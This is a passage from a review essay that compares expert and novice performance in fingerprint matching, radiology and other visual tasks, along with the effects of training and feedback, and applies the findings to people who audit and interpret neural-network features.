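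Good search habits also depend on the format of the image. When radiologists looked for nodules in chest CT scans, some searched each whole slice before moving to the next. Others kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the stack, so that nodules popped into view. The scrollers found 60% of the nodules, compared with 48% for the other group. They were also more experienced, which could explain part of the gap, but a follow-up study found that residents did better when told to scroll. For auditors, the equivalent might be knowing how to move through a tool's displays, which is a different skill from understanding each display.

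### Telling similar prints apart

Fingerprint experiments show more precisely where the experts' advantage lies, because researchers can use prints of known origin. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, tested 36 Australian police examiners, with an average of 16.4 years of experience, and 36 people with no experience. Everyone judged the same 48 pairs, each with a simulated crime-scene print and a clean print. In 24 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. In the other 24, the clean print was a close lookalike that the researchers found by searching a national database of about 67 million prints. Participants had 20 seconds for each of the first 44 pairs and unlimited time for the last four. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the average rates.

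| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs judged "same", 20 seconds | 71% | 71% |
| Lookalike pairs judged "same", 20 seconds | 8.5% | 50% |
| d′, 20 seconds | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Matching pairs judged "same", no time limit | 85% | 76% |
| Lookalike pairs judged "same", no time limit | 2.8% | 60% |
| d′, no time limit | 2.9 | 0.5 |

With 20 seconds to look, experts and novices recognised matching prints equally often, but the experts were better at rejecting lookalikes. A test of only matching pairs would therefore have shown no benefit from 16 years of experience. The figures without a time limit are less precise because each person judged only two lookalikes, and the experts' 2.8% error rate is two mistakes in 72 judgments.

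Tangen and colleagues then simulated majority votes. Groups of novices recognised more of the matching pairs than individual novices did, but even with 35 voters they accepted about half of the lookalikes, evidently because many lookalikes fooled most novices. On the pairs without a time limit, groups of three experts made no false matches, while groups of three novices falsely matched 79% of the lookalikes.

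Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, added a third type of pair, in which the two prints came from different fingers picked at random. Twenty experts and 20 novices saw each pair for either 2 or 60 seconds. Judging from the averages in the paper, both groups got about 75% of the matching pairs right. On random pairs, the experts scored about 97% and the novices 73%. On lookalikes, the experts scored about 87% and the novices 45%. The gap was about 25 points on random pairs and more than 40 on lookalikes. If network features are anything like fingerprints, a test in which people tell a strongly activating photograph from an unrelated one will understate what an expert can add, and a test with near-misses will show it better.

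The experts outperformed the novices even with only two seconds, and a full minute raised the experts' accuracy by about 20 points, compared with about 7 for the novices. Training manuals and expert witnesses describe fingerprint comparison as slow, careful analysis, but Thompson and Tangen concluded that much of it is faster and less deliberate than that. The experts' large gain from the extra time suggests that slow analysis still contributes substantially.

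Three more experiments limited information in other ways. The first covered prints with visual noise until three examiners thought too little detail remained for an identification. Thirteen experts still judged 87% of these pairs correctly, against 72% for 30 novices. In the second, 16 experts and 42 novices saw one print for five seconds, a blank screen for five seconds, and then the second print. The experts accepted fewer of the matching pairs than the novices did (54% against 62%), but also far fewer of the lookalikes (18% against 55%). These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for the experts and 0.2 for the novices. The experts' advantage disappeared in the third, a memory test in which people studied 50 prints and tried to recognise new impressions of the same fingers after five minutes. Both groups scored around chance, though the experts were again more reluctant to say yes.

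One explanation of these results is that examiners compare new prints with a large store of earlier cases. Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014) argue in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* that examiners learn from these cases how much two impressions of one finger can differ, for instance through pressure or smudging, and how alike two different fingers can look. A novice who sees an odd mark doesn't know whether to treat it as evidence or as dirt. A beginner faces the same problem with the swirls in a feature visualization.

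It is less clear that examiners see prints as wholes, as radiologists seem to see X-rays. Thompson and Tangen expected experts to do worse when prints were inverted, but found no difference. *Beyond minutiae* cites another study that adapted a standard face recognition test and found only weak evidence of holistic processing in examiners. But an earlier experiment recorded a delayed brain response when examiners looked at inverted prints, so the question remains open.

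### Knowing which details matter

Some parts of a fingerprint, such as its centre or a point where a ridge ends, help to distinguish it from others, while long stretches of ordinary ridges do not. Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021), in *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, tested whether experts outperform novices only when searching for the useful parts. They recruited 44 accredited examiners and matched each with a novice of the same gender and similar age and education. Each novice earned a bonus if they did as well as their matched expert.

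Participants saw a small fragment of a print and had to click on the same fragment in a larger image. Half of the fragments contained useful features. Half of the larger images were normal prints, and in the other half the researchers had scrambled everything except the fragment. The score combined speed and accuracy, with 0 as the average and higher scores meaning better performance. On useful fragments, experts scored 1.04 and novices 0.16. On less useful fragments, experts scored −0.68 and novices −0.52, which was not a significant difference. Experts also did better than novices in normal prints (0.42 against −0.22) but not in scrambled ones (−0.06 against −0.15).

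These averages fit the idea that expertise consists of knowing what matters and where to expect it, but the detailed results fit it less neatly. Robson and colleagues had predicted that experts would do better only with useful fragments in normal prints, but experts also found useful fragments more efficiently in scrambled prints (0.70 against 0.00). Perhaps they could hold more of a useful fragment in mind while searching. When the fragments were less useful and the prints were scrambled, novices did better than experts.

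In a second task, the same participants looked for the one difference between two otherwise identical prints. Experts again did better with normal prints (1.15 against 0.30) but not with scrambled ones. This time they had a clear advantage whether the change affected a useful feature or an unremarkable ridge, probably because they didn't know in advance what to look for and had to check everything. Experts therefore seem to focus on useful details when the task allows it. The researchers also changed their main measure after collecting the data, because most people found nearly all the fragments and accuracy alone could not separate the groups. The scrambled-print result is firmer than the one about useful features because it appeared in both tasks.

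Because experts ignore irrelevant detail, they can miss something unexpected in it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, gave 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices six pairs of prints to compare and hid the outline of a gorilla in the last pair. For half of the participants, the gorilla covered nearly the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 analysts did, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair. The analysts were much better at comparing prints, getting 93% of their comparisons right while novices got 69%. When the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, six analysts and four novices noticed it, a difference that was not significant.

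These groups are small, and the analysts were about twenty years older on average. The difference for the large gorilla also disappears if only unprompted mentions count as noticing it. Other studies point the other way. In one, four of 24 radiologists noticed a gorilla in a lung scan and none of the novices did. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference well within the margin of error. Expertise at a task evidently does little to help people notice things outside it. That matters for auditors, who may not know what kind of fault they are looking for.

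### Years of experience are a poor measure of skill

Studies usually classify people as experts by job title or years of service, but Waite and colleagues list several cases in which these did not reliably predict performance. One study of lung nodules in CT scans found no significant correlation between experience and detection, and at least one first-year resident outperformed a specialist in chest radiology. Another found no difference among radiologists with 3 to 15 years of experience. Still, senior radiologists are more accurate than beginners in many studies, especially with faint abnormalities. Waite and colleagues conclude that experience is necessary but not sufficient for expertise, and they recommend defining experts by their performance.

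The fingerprint studies also suggest that skill levels off early. Trainees averaging 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as experts averaging 17.5. Among the 44 examiners in the search study, who had worked for 5 to 40 years, experience had a correlation of only 0.05 with accuracy at finding fragments. With so few people, the true correlation could be from about −0.25 to 0.34. All of them had also passed the same accreditation, which would have removed the weakest, so the study provides little evidence about the first few years.

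A recent pilot study shows how hard it is to settle the question with a small test. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026), 27 radiologists, two breast physicians and six final-year trainees judged 30 mammograms with calcium deposits, ten of which showed cancer. The nine radiologists with up to ten years' experience caught 72.2% of the cancers, and the trainees caught 53.3% (p = 0.042).

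The apparent benefit of experience did not extend to radiologists with longer careers, who did not differ significantly from the trainees on any of the study's five measures. If the overall average of 63% covers all 35 readers, the remaining twenty caught about 62% of the cancers. Eighteen of those twenty had been in their jobs for more than ten years.

The results for weekly workload are equally mixed. Readers who saw 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared 58.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 74.6% for those who saw no more than 20 (p = 0.041). The busier readers caught more of the cancers, 68.8% compared with 59.2%, but not significantly more (p = 0.12). These rates give a d′ of about 0.7 for the busier readers and 0.9 for the others, so there is no sign that the busier readers were more skilled. They seem to have been more willing to recall women for more tests.

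The test had ten cancers, so the gap between the radiologists' 72% and the trainees' 53% is about two cancers per reader, and one or two unusual cases could have produced it. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (59% to 85% for the radiologists, 39% to 68% for the trainees). Lewis and colleagues also compared several groupings of readers on five measures, so a few p-values just under 0.05 would not be surprising even if experience had no effect. The readers could not ask for magnified images, which they often would do in practice. Lewis and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

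They also ran an AI model on the same mammograms. It caught 80% of the cancers and cleared 75% of the other women, but the researchers had picked its threshold using these same cases, which inflates both figures. The AI and the people struggled with mostly different images. The AI got seven cases wrong, and there were six that most of the readers got wrong, but only one case was in both groups. An AI evaluator that matches an expert's average score may therefore make quite different mistakes.

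### Where a domain of expertise ends

Most of the evidence suggests that perceptual skill is specific to a domain, so a good radiologist is not necessarily good at finding things outside medical images. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd, and senior radiologists were no better than beginners at finding hospitals on a map.

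Searston and Tangen (2017), in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, tested transfer directly by changing both the task and the type of image. In their first experiment, 16 fingerprint experts and 16 students looked for the odd one out among 40 prints, such as a single loop pattern among whorls. The experts found it 92% of the time and the students 32%, at about the same speed. Both groups then searched for an upside-down male face among 39 upside-down female ones, or the reverse. The experts found it 74% of the time and the students 61%, a smaller difference that was not significant, and the experts took nearly twice as long.

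In the second experiment, another 16 experts and 16 students saw two prints, or two inverted faces, for 400 milliseconds and judged whether they came from the same finger or person. The researchers measured skill with A′, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With prints, the experts scored 0.78 and the students 0.72, a small but significant difference. With faces, the experts scored 0.59 and the students 0.57.

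The first experiment is good evidence that the skill is specific to fingerprints, because the experts' advantage was significantly larger with fingerprints than with faces. The second experiment is weaker evidence. The experts' advantage was significant with prints but not with faces, which does not show that the two advantages differed in size, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.26). The inverted faces were also so difficult that there was little room for anyone to do well. In both experiments, people who did better with prints also tended to do better with faces (r = 0.44 and 0.50), so some general ability probably plays a part too.

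*Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for wider transfer. The researchers showed four illusions to 44 people who read medical images for a living or were training as radiologists, and to 107 students. In one illusion, a circle looks larger when smaller circles surround it. The experts picked the circle that was really larger 49% of the time, against 29% for the students. They also did better on two of the other three illusions, though on one of those two only when the real difference in size was large.

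The experts' greater resistance to the illusions could come from practice in ignoring misleading surroundings, or people who already have this ability may be more likely to go into radiology. Neither years of experience nor the number of images a person read each day predicted resistance, which is evidence against the practice explanation. The experts were also older than the students, with an average age of 36 compared with 22, though age did not predict the results. Judging the size of circles is also very different from finding a fault in an unfamiliar type of image.

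Expertise can be narrow even within a profession. Radiologists read screening mammograms to find anything suspicious among mostly healthy women, and diagnostic mammograms to analyse a known abnormality. Waite and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists' skill at one task was only moderately related to their skill at the other. A domain of expertise is therefore a class of images and the distinctions a person has learned to draw within it. Fingerprint examiners can handle a new task, such as finding a loop among whorls, as long as it uses distinctions they already know.

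By that standard, an engineer who knows machine learning but hasn't practiced reading feature visualizations is a novice at reading them. An auditor with long practice on one image-recognition network might keep much of the skill when asked a different question about it, but could lose it when moving to a language model, where the evidence is mostly text. Engineers may still reason better about what a feature could be doing, but experiments on X-rays and fingerprints cannot measure how much that helps.

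## How training and feedback change evaluators

Qualified examiners chose their profession, passed its tests and stayed in it, so comparing them with novices can't show how much of their skill came from training. Studies that test people before and after a lesson measure the effect of training better, especially if they include an untrained group. A lesson can raise evaluators' discriminability (d′), shift their response criterion or make them agree more with each other.

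### Caution can come before skill

Fingerprint trainees seem to become cautious before they become accurate. Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment that compared novices and qualified examiners with two groups of trainees. The new trainees had taken a five-week full-time course or worked for six months. They were no better than novices at telling matching prints from lookalikes, but they were less willing to declare a match. The other trainees, who averaged 3.5 years of experience, were nearly as accurate as the examiners. This evidence is indirect because the experiment compared different people instead of following the same trainees over time. The matching pairs also came from real cases, in which the true answer is never certain.

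More caution can easily be mistaken for more skill. Suppose a beginner has a d′ of 0.6 and a c of 0, and so wrongly accepts 38% of lookalikes. If training raises c to 0.5 but leaves d′ unchanged, the beginner wrongly accepts only 21%. A course that tested beginners only on lookalikes would appear very successful, even though the share of true matches they recognise would also fall, from 62% to 42%.

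Training can also make people less cautious. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 doctors in Vietnam 60 mammograms to read. Twenty-two showed cancer, mostly the star-shaped masses that earlier research had found Vietnamese radiologists often missed. Afterward, the doctors saw their marks next to the true location and type of each cancer. A day later, they read 60 new mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer.

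On the new set, the share of cancer cases they caught was 11.4% higher, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared was 18.5% lower. These changes are relative, so a 20.6% improvement for star-shaped masses meant that detection rose from about 50% to 60%.

The doctors had more hits but also more false alarms, which a laxer criterion for reporting cancer would produce. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on any one threshold, fell by 5.4%, so there is no sign that the doctors became better at telling women with cancer from women without it. They did become better at locating the cancer, as a related measure that gives credit only for marks on the cancer itself rose by 11%. Agreement between the doctors did not improve, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63 on the first set and 0.57 on the second.

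All these comparisons are uncertain because the second set was harder and the study had no untrained group. Three quarters of the second set's cancers were in dense breasts, where they are difficult to see, compared with 36% in the first set. Still, the lesson could have encouraged false alarms. Trieu and colleagues picked the cancers to show doctors what they tended to miss, but didn't pick normal mammograms to show what they could safely dismiss. An auditor who practises only on models with known faults might likewise learn to report more faults in sound models.

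### Short lessons that raise skill

A lesson is more likely to raise d′ if it tells people which details are informative. Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments with 551 people (*Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*). Their lesson took about five and a half minutes and taught participants to look for rare features. Ridges that split in two are common, so prints from different people could easily share that feature. Enclosures, where a ridge splits and then rejoins, are much rarer, so a shared enclosure is stronger evidence of a match.

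Participants judged pairs of prints before and after the lesson. The non-matching pairs were lookalikes from a database search. The control groups took a short course on resolving conflicts. The later d′ values in the table for the trained groups in Experiment 2 are calculated from the reported gains.

| | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: novices, lesson on faces and fingerprints | 0.84 | 1.01 |
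| Experiment 1: novices, control course | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Experiment 2: novices, lesson on fingerprints only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2: novices, lesson on faces and fingerprints | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Experiment 2: novices, control course | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 3: novices, lesson on fingerprints only | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 3: professional examiners, lesson on fingerprints only | 3.03 | 3.30 |

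Experiment 2 provides the best evidence that the lesson helps novices. In Experiment 1, the two groups already differed before the lesson, and the control group got worse for no clear reason. In Experiment 2, the groups started level and only the trained ones improved, by about 0.2, with no significant change in their criterion. The 52 novices in Experiment 3 did not improve. Growns and colleagues then pooled the experiments, leaving out the Experiment 3 novices who had taken a lesson on faces first, and the data still strongly favoured a benefit.

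The 52 examiners, who had 13 years' experience on average, improved by 0.27. They recognised about four more matching pairs in every hundred, while novices had improved by rejecting more lookalikes. The examiners were probably already too good at rejecting lookalikes to improve much at it. The lesson on faces, which they also took, did not improve their d′ at fingerprints but made them more cautious, raising c from 0.12 to 0.32. An irrelevant lesson can therefore change how often trained people report a match.

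The lesson closed less than a tenth of the gap between novices and professionals. It raised d′ by 0.2, while the two groups in Experiment 3 were 2.3 apart before training. Participants took the second test immediately after the lesson, and nobody checked whether the benefit lasted.

Other short lessons have done more, apparently because much of the skill was in recognizing a few cues. Growns and colleagues cite a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that takes years to master. Researchers interviewed professionals and found that much of the judgment depended on whether one small bump was convex. A minute of instruction about the bump improved novices' performance by nearly 40%. In another study, six minutes of training on ears, scars and moles made novices 6% more accurate at matching photographs of faces, which is about half of professional facial examiners' advantage.

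Interpretability researchers could try the same approach by finding out what skilled readers of feature visualizations look at and teaching it to others. How much this would help depends on whether the skill relies on a few cues, as with the chicks, or on thousands of remembered cases, as it seems to with fingerprints.

### Practice with answers

Novices can also learn from feedback on many examples. In one study, people without medical knowledge learned to recognise hip fractures in X-rays with about 90% accuracy after two training sessions, compared with 94% for experts. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023) cites this result and describes a harder task, in which 90 novices graded the amount of fat in a liver from 1 to 7 on ultrasound images. The average grade from five experts counted as the right answer. Over four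 sessions, the novices graded 400 images and saw the right answer after each one.

Their average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade but stayed about 0.45 of a grade above the experts', so an hour of practice closed roughly three fifths of the gap. Most of the learning happened in the first session. In the last 20 trials of each of the four sessions, their average error was 1.36, 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 grades.

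Another 71 novices practised by comparing two livers side by side. On each trial, they were told the two grades and had to match each grade to a liver. They became good at this but improved much less on the original grading test, where their error fell by about 0.33. Marris and colleagues suggest that these novices learned to spot differences between two livers without learning what each grade looks like. They had also seen only half as many images of each liver, which may explain part of the result.

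People who practice on forced-choice interpretability tests might become very good at picking the right picture but still be poor at judging whether a single feature is faulty.

People with related expertise need less training, but a day is usually not enough. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2022) taught 37 British mammogram readers to read a shortened type of breast MRI scan. The one-day course included 29 practice scans with instant feedback. Some months later, the readers judged 125 new scans and could still consult the practice scans and course notes. Overall, they recognised 86% of the breasts with cancer and correctly cleared 86% of the others.

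This average combines two different groups. The 17 readers who already read full breast MRI scans at work caught 89% of the cancers and cleared 90% of the healthy breasts. The 20 newcomers caught 83% and cleared 82%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.5 for the experienced readers and 1.9 for the newcomers, with a criterion close to 0 in both groups. Unlike the new fingerprint trainees, the newcomers were about as cautious as the experienced readers, but they were less accurate. They also agreed with each other less (kappa of 0.51, against 0.73) and took about a third longer per scan.

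Nobody tested these readers before the one-day course, so the study does not show how much they learned from it. The newcomers correctly identified 82% of healthy breasts, short of an American benchmark of more than 85%, though the combined group passed it. But five of the 20 newcomers were about as accurate as the experienced readers, another sign that job history is a poor guide to skill.

### Agreeing with the teacher

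Agreement between evaluators can rise quickly when they have been following different conventions. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, Goedegebuure, Boellaard and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists and trainees to measure the length of part of the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the body, on 20 scans. This length helps predict whether a man will be incontinent after prostate surgery. Participants then followed one of three programmes and measured the same scans again a week after it ended.

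One of the three groups received only written instructions. Another studied 40 practice cases over a month and got feedback on each. The third worked through the same 40 cases in a six-hour online class with experts. Among the 81 people who finished, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 with written instructions, from 0.54 to 0.76 with self-study and from 0.52 to 0.74 with the class. The average error fell from 3.3 to about 2.2 millimetres in every group.

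Written instructions probably worked so well because the task was simple. Many participants had never taken this measurement, and the instructions explained where it should start and end. After training, the average measurement in each group was about a millimetre longer, which suggests that people had adopted a common definition.

The fall in error is partly tied to the rise in agreement. There is no objective measurement of this length, so the "right" answer was the average of measurements by two experts, who also helped teach the class. Participants who adopted their teachers' convention would score better even if another convention predicted incontinence more accurately. The study also had no untrained group, so it's unclear how much people would have improved just by measuring the same 20 scans twice. Interpretability researchers could run into the same problem if they trained people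 to describe features in a house style and then took the higher agreement as evidence that the descriptions were correct.

Evidence is mixed on whether feedback adds anything to practice. Goedegebuure and colleagues cite a study of prostate cancer detection in which readers improved steeply over about 40 cases. Feedback made them more confident but did not significantly affect their accuracy. In a study of rectal cancer, by contrast, individual feedback was the most effective part of the training.

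### When experience produces reliable judgment

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is the most influential account of when experts' intuitions deserve trust. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who wrote it, had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which an expert is reminded of a stored pattern by something in the situation and draws the answer from that pattern.

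People can learn reliable judgment from experience only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building often gives signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn them. Nobody can learn to pick winning stocks from public information this way, because any reliable cue would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the two conditions are connected, since experience can give accurate feedback only on a predictable task.

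Experts may not be able to name the cues they rely on. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers went through specific cases with them and identified the signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A follow-up study confirmed these signs with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training programme for new staff.

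Predicting the activation of a unit in a neural network comes close to meeting both conditions. The network determines a correct answer for any picture, and an experimenter can show it immediately, as Borowski and colleagues did after every trial. Their participants' high accuracy with photographs shows that the units they tested were fairly regular. With enough practice, people could plausibly develop real intuition for this task, at least within one network.

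Naming a feature meets the conditions less well, because the network's activations don't include a correct name. Feedback can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked environments" for settings where experience teaches people the wrong thing. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A milder version could occur when a researcher checks a feature's name only against pictures that activate it strongly. The name will usually seem right, even if the feature also responds weakly to many unrelated things.

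Auditing a whole model meets the conditions least well. An auditor who wrongly declares a model sound may never find out, or may find out years later, after the model has been replaced. Researchers can provide feedback by implanting faults and revealing them after the audit, and AuditBench's 56 models could be used for such practice. But auditors would then learn what implanted faults look like, which would help only if naturally occurring faults look similar. The cues that indicate a fault may also change from one model to the next.

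Before trusting an auditor's judgment, it would be safer to ask whether they have had a chance to learn that kind of judgment from feedback than to ask how confident they are. Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so several weak clues that repeat each other can produce strong confidence. In an audit, ten pictures that all activate the same feature might have this effect.

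People can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Financial auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Similarly, someone who is excellent at predicting activations could have no special ability to recognise deception by a model.

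### A procedure for working without feedback

If auditors can't get feedback, they may still do better with a fixed procedure. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University tested one in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course in AI or machine learning. The participants watched an AI agent lose a simplified version of *StarCraft II* and looked for problems in its reasoning.

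Before each move, the agent uses neural networks to predict the results of various actions and its chance of winning after each. Participants saw part of this search as a tree, with a branch for each action. The tree contained ten known errors, five in predicted game states and five in predicted outcomes. In one, the agent predicted two new troops of a certain type from a building that could produce only one per round. The errors came from the agent itself, but the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

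The researchers adapted the procedure from the US Army's after-action reviews and flipped a coin to decide which participants would use it. These participants had to say what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They also finished examining one row of the tree before moving to another and could label the problems they found. The other group saw the same tree and could explore it in any order.

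| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified an error | 18% | 12% |

People who used the procedure reported twice as many problems, and a larger share of their reports were right (p = 0.046). Being less cautious should, by itself, have lowered that share, so they seem to have become better at finding errors as well as readier to report them. d′ can't be calculated because the study had no fixed set of sound cases on which to count false alarms. The share of errors found was about three times as high among the procedure's users. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find a given error, but that figure is an odds ratio.

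The procedure may have worked largely by making people look at the evidence longer and more evenly. Its users spent significantly more time on the task and could not leave a row half finished. Radiologists' errors are also mostly failures to notice something, so a rule that requires auditors to review all the evidence could help even if it teaches them nothing about interpreting it. To separate the effect of more thorough looking from that of better interpretation, researchers would have to give both groups the same amount of time.

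Alan Fern, one of the researchers, told the university's writer that good tools were "only part of the story" (Frandzel, 2022, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*). Even with both the tool and the procedure, participants missed more than three quarters of the errors, and more than four fifths of their reports were wrong. The two-hour sessions were probably too short. Participants also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they never found out whether a problem they reported was real. When they asked, the researchers declined to answer, since people who debug software have no one to tell them either.

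The most successful users of the procedure tended to label problems using concepts from AI, such as "bad prediction" (r = 0.54), or from arithmetic or the game. These concepts may help people find errors, or more capable people may be more likely to use them. Because Khanna and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken a course in AI, their experiment can't show whether people who already understood how the agent worked would have found more errors.

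## Lay and expert raters compared on network features

Borowski and colleagues compared people who knew about neural networks with people who did not, using the trial in which a rater picks one of two photographs. They found no significant difference, although they had expected the experts to do better. Partly because of that result, members of the same group switched to crowd workers, who have since given well over 100,000 answers about network features.

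### Ten experts and thirteen lay participants

The second of the paper's two experiments compared 10 experts with 13 lay participants. Participants counted as experts if they were familiar with convolutional networks. The first author explained the task to everyone in person. Each participant did 160 scored trials in a laboratory, half with photographs as reference images and half with synthetic images. Each trial showed either one or nine strongly activating reference images, sometimes alongside an equal number of weakly activating ones. Both groups saw the same images.

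With nine images of each kind, the 23 participants averaged 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The paper shows separate averages for experts and lay participants only in a bar chart, but the two groups did not differ significantly (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = 0.44). F compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group, and chance alone usually gives a value around 1. The difference between photographs and synthetic images was significant (F(1,21) = 230, p < 0.001). Both groups did better with photographs, and the size of this benefit did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.53).

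The experiment was much better at comparing the two kinds of picture than at comparing experts with lay participants. Every participant saw both kinds of picture, so differences in general ability cancelled out of the first comparison, but the second depended on which people were in the groups of ten and 13. An F of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.33 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. With so few people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which would put the average expert ahead of almost nine in ten lay participants.

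The detectable gap in percentage points depends on how much individual averages varied, which the paper does not report. The gap would be about 6 points if the standard deviation of those averages were 5 points, and about 10 points if the standard deviation were 8. The result therefore makes a very large expert advantage unlikely on this task, but it does not show that the groups were equal, which would take an equivalence test.

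Borowski and colleagues also looked for differences among the experts. With synthetic images, accuracy rose with experience of feature visualization in this experiment but fell with experience in the first, in which all ten participants were experts. Some of these subgroups had only one member, so neither trend is informative. The researchers had thought that computational neuroscientists might score higher, because many know similar images from research on monkeys and rodents, but they scored about the same as specialists in computer vision and machine learning.

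The task gave experts few chances to use their knowledge. Participants said they relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, which people can match without knowing how a convolutional network works. Participants also saw the right answer after every trial, and lay participants in particular said this helped them learn new strategies. In the experiment on grading liver scans, novices with feedback made most of their progress in the first session. Lay participants here may have caught up in a similar way, and a score averaged over all 160 trials could hide an early advantage for experts.

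### Crowd workers and two authors

A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues gave participants the harder task, using two partly covered copies of a photograph. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. In four of them, participants saw nine reference images, which were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important spot. Accuracy was 66% to 67% in all four conditions and 60% in the fifth, which had no reference images.

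The two experts, who were the paper's first authors, did only 1 to 6% better than the crowd workers, although they went through the same photographs about six times, once to label the main objects and once for each condition. The 2020 experiment could easily have missed an advantage this small.

The small gap could mean that crowd workers read the reference images about as well as experts do, or that the images contain little that would help anyone with this task. An expert can't tell which part of a dog activates the unit, for example, if the images don't show it. This second explanation seems likelier because a simple rule that ignores the unit was right 63% of the time. The rule picks the copy whose patch hides the less varied part of the photograph. People who saw the reference images scored only about 4 points higher.

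Participants agreed with each other only moderately. Average Cohen's kappa was no higher than 0.40, either between pairs of participants or between participants and simple rules. On a two-choice task where people pick each side about equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means they give the same answer on 70% of trials. Two people who are each right 67% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on only 56%. So at the upper end of the range, participants shared some mistakes as well as correct answers. Their answers most closely matched a rule based on where people tend to look in a photograph, so some of the agreement probably came from what caught their attention.

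These lay raters were trained for the task. They read long instructions with a worked example, then practised on easy units in blocks of four trials, with feedback after each. Those with reference images had to get a whole block right within five attempts. There was no feedback in the 18 scored trials. The researchers replaced anyone who failed hidden checks, such as trials with an obvious answer.

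Before relying on crowd workers, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original photograph trial online with 260 of them. The table compares the results with those from the laboratory. In every case, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images.

| Raters | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experts, laboratory | 92% | 82% |
| Ten other experts and 13 lay participants, laboratory | 91% | 72% |
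| 260 crowd workers, online | 84% | 65% |

Raters scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images each time, and Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that the setting does not influence the outcome. This holds for the ranking of the two image types but not for the scores. Crowd workers scored 8 points below the first group of experts with photographs and 17 points below them with synthetic images. The well-known figures of 92% and 82% are experts' scores.

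Expertise may explain part of this drop, but the groups differed in other ways. Each crowd worker did nine scored trials, compared with 45 for each kind of reference image in the first laboratory experiment, and so had less time to learn. The units also differed, and judging by the second row of the table, those in the second experiment were probably harder to interpret from synthetic images. If the experts in that row had again scored 82% with synthetic images, the lay participants would have had to average 64% to bring the overall figure down to 72%. The test that found no significant difference between the two groups would very probably have detected an 18-point gap.

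### How the crowd became the standard

The 2020 paper suggested that future studies might not need selected experts and could use larger groups of lay participants, although it warned that moving from the laboratory to the internet has its own problems. The 2021 paper cites the lack of a significant difference between experts and lay participants to support using a crowdsourcing site, but that finding came from 23 people and did not rule out an expert advantage of several points.

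*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest study in this line of research, used the photograph trial to compare nine image-recognition models. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as reference images, the models scored around 80%, and the newest were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. A study of this size would hardly have been possible with experts. The researchers estimated that testing every unit in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000 even with crowd workers.

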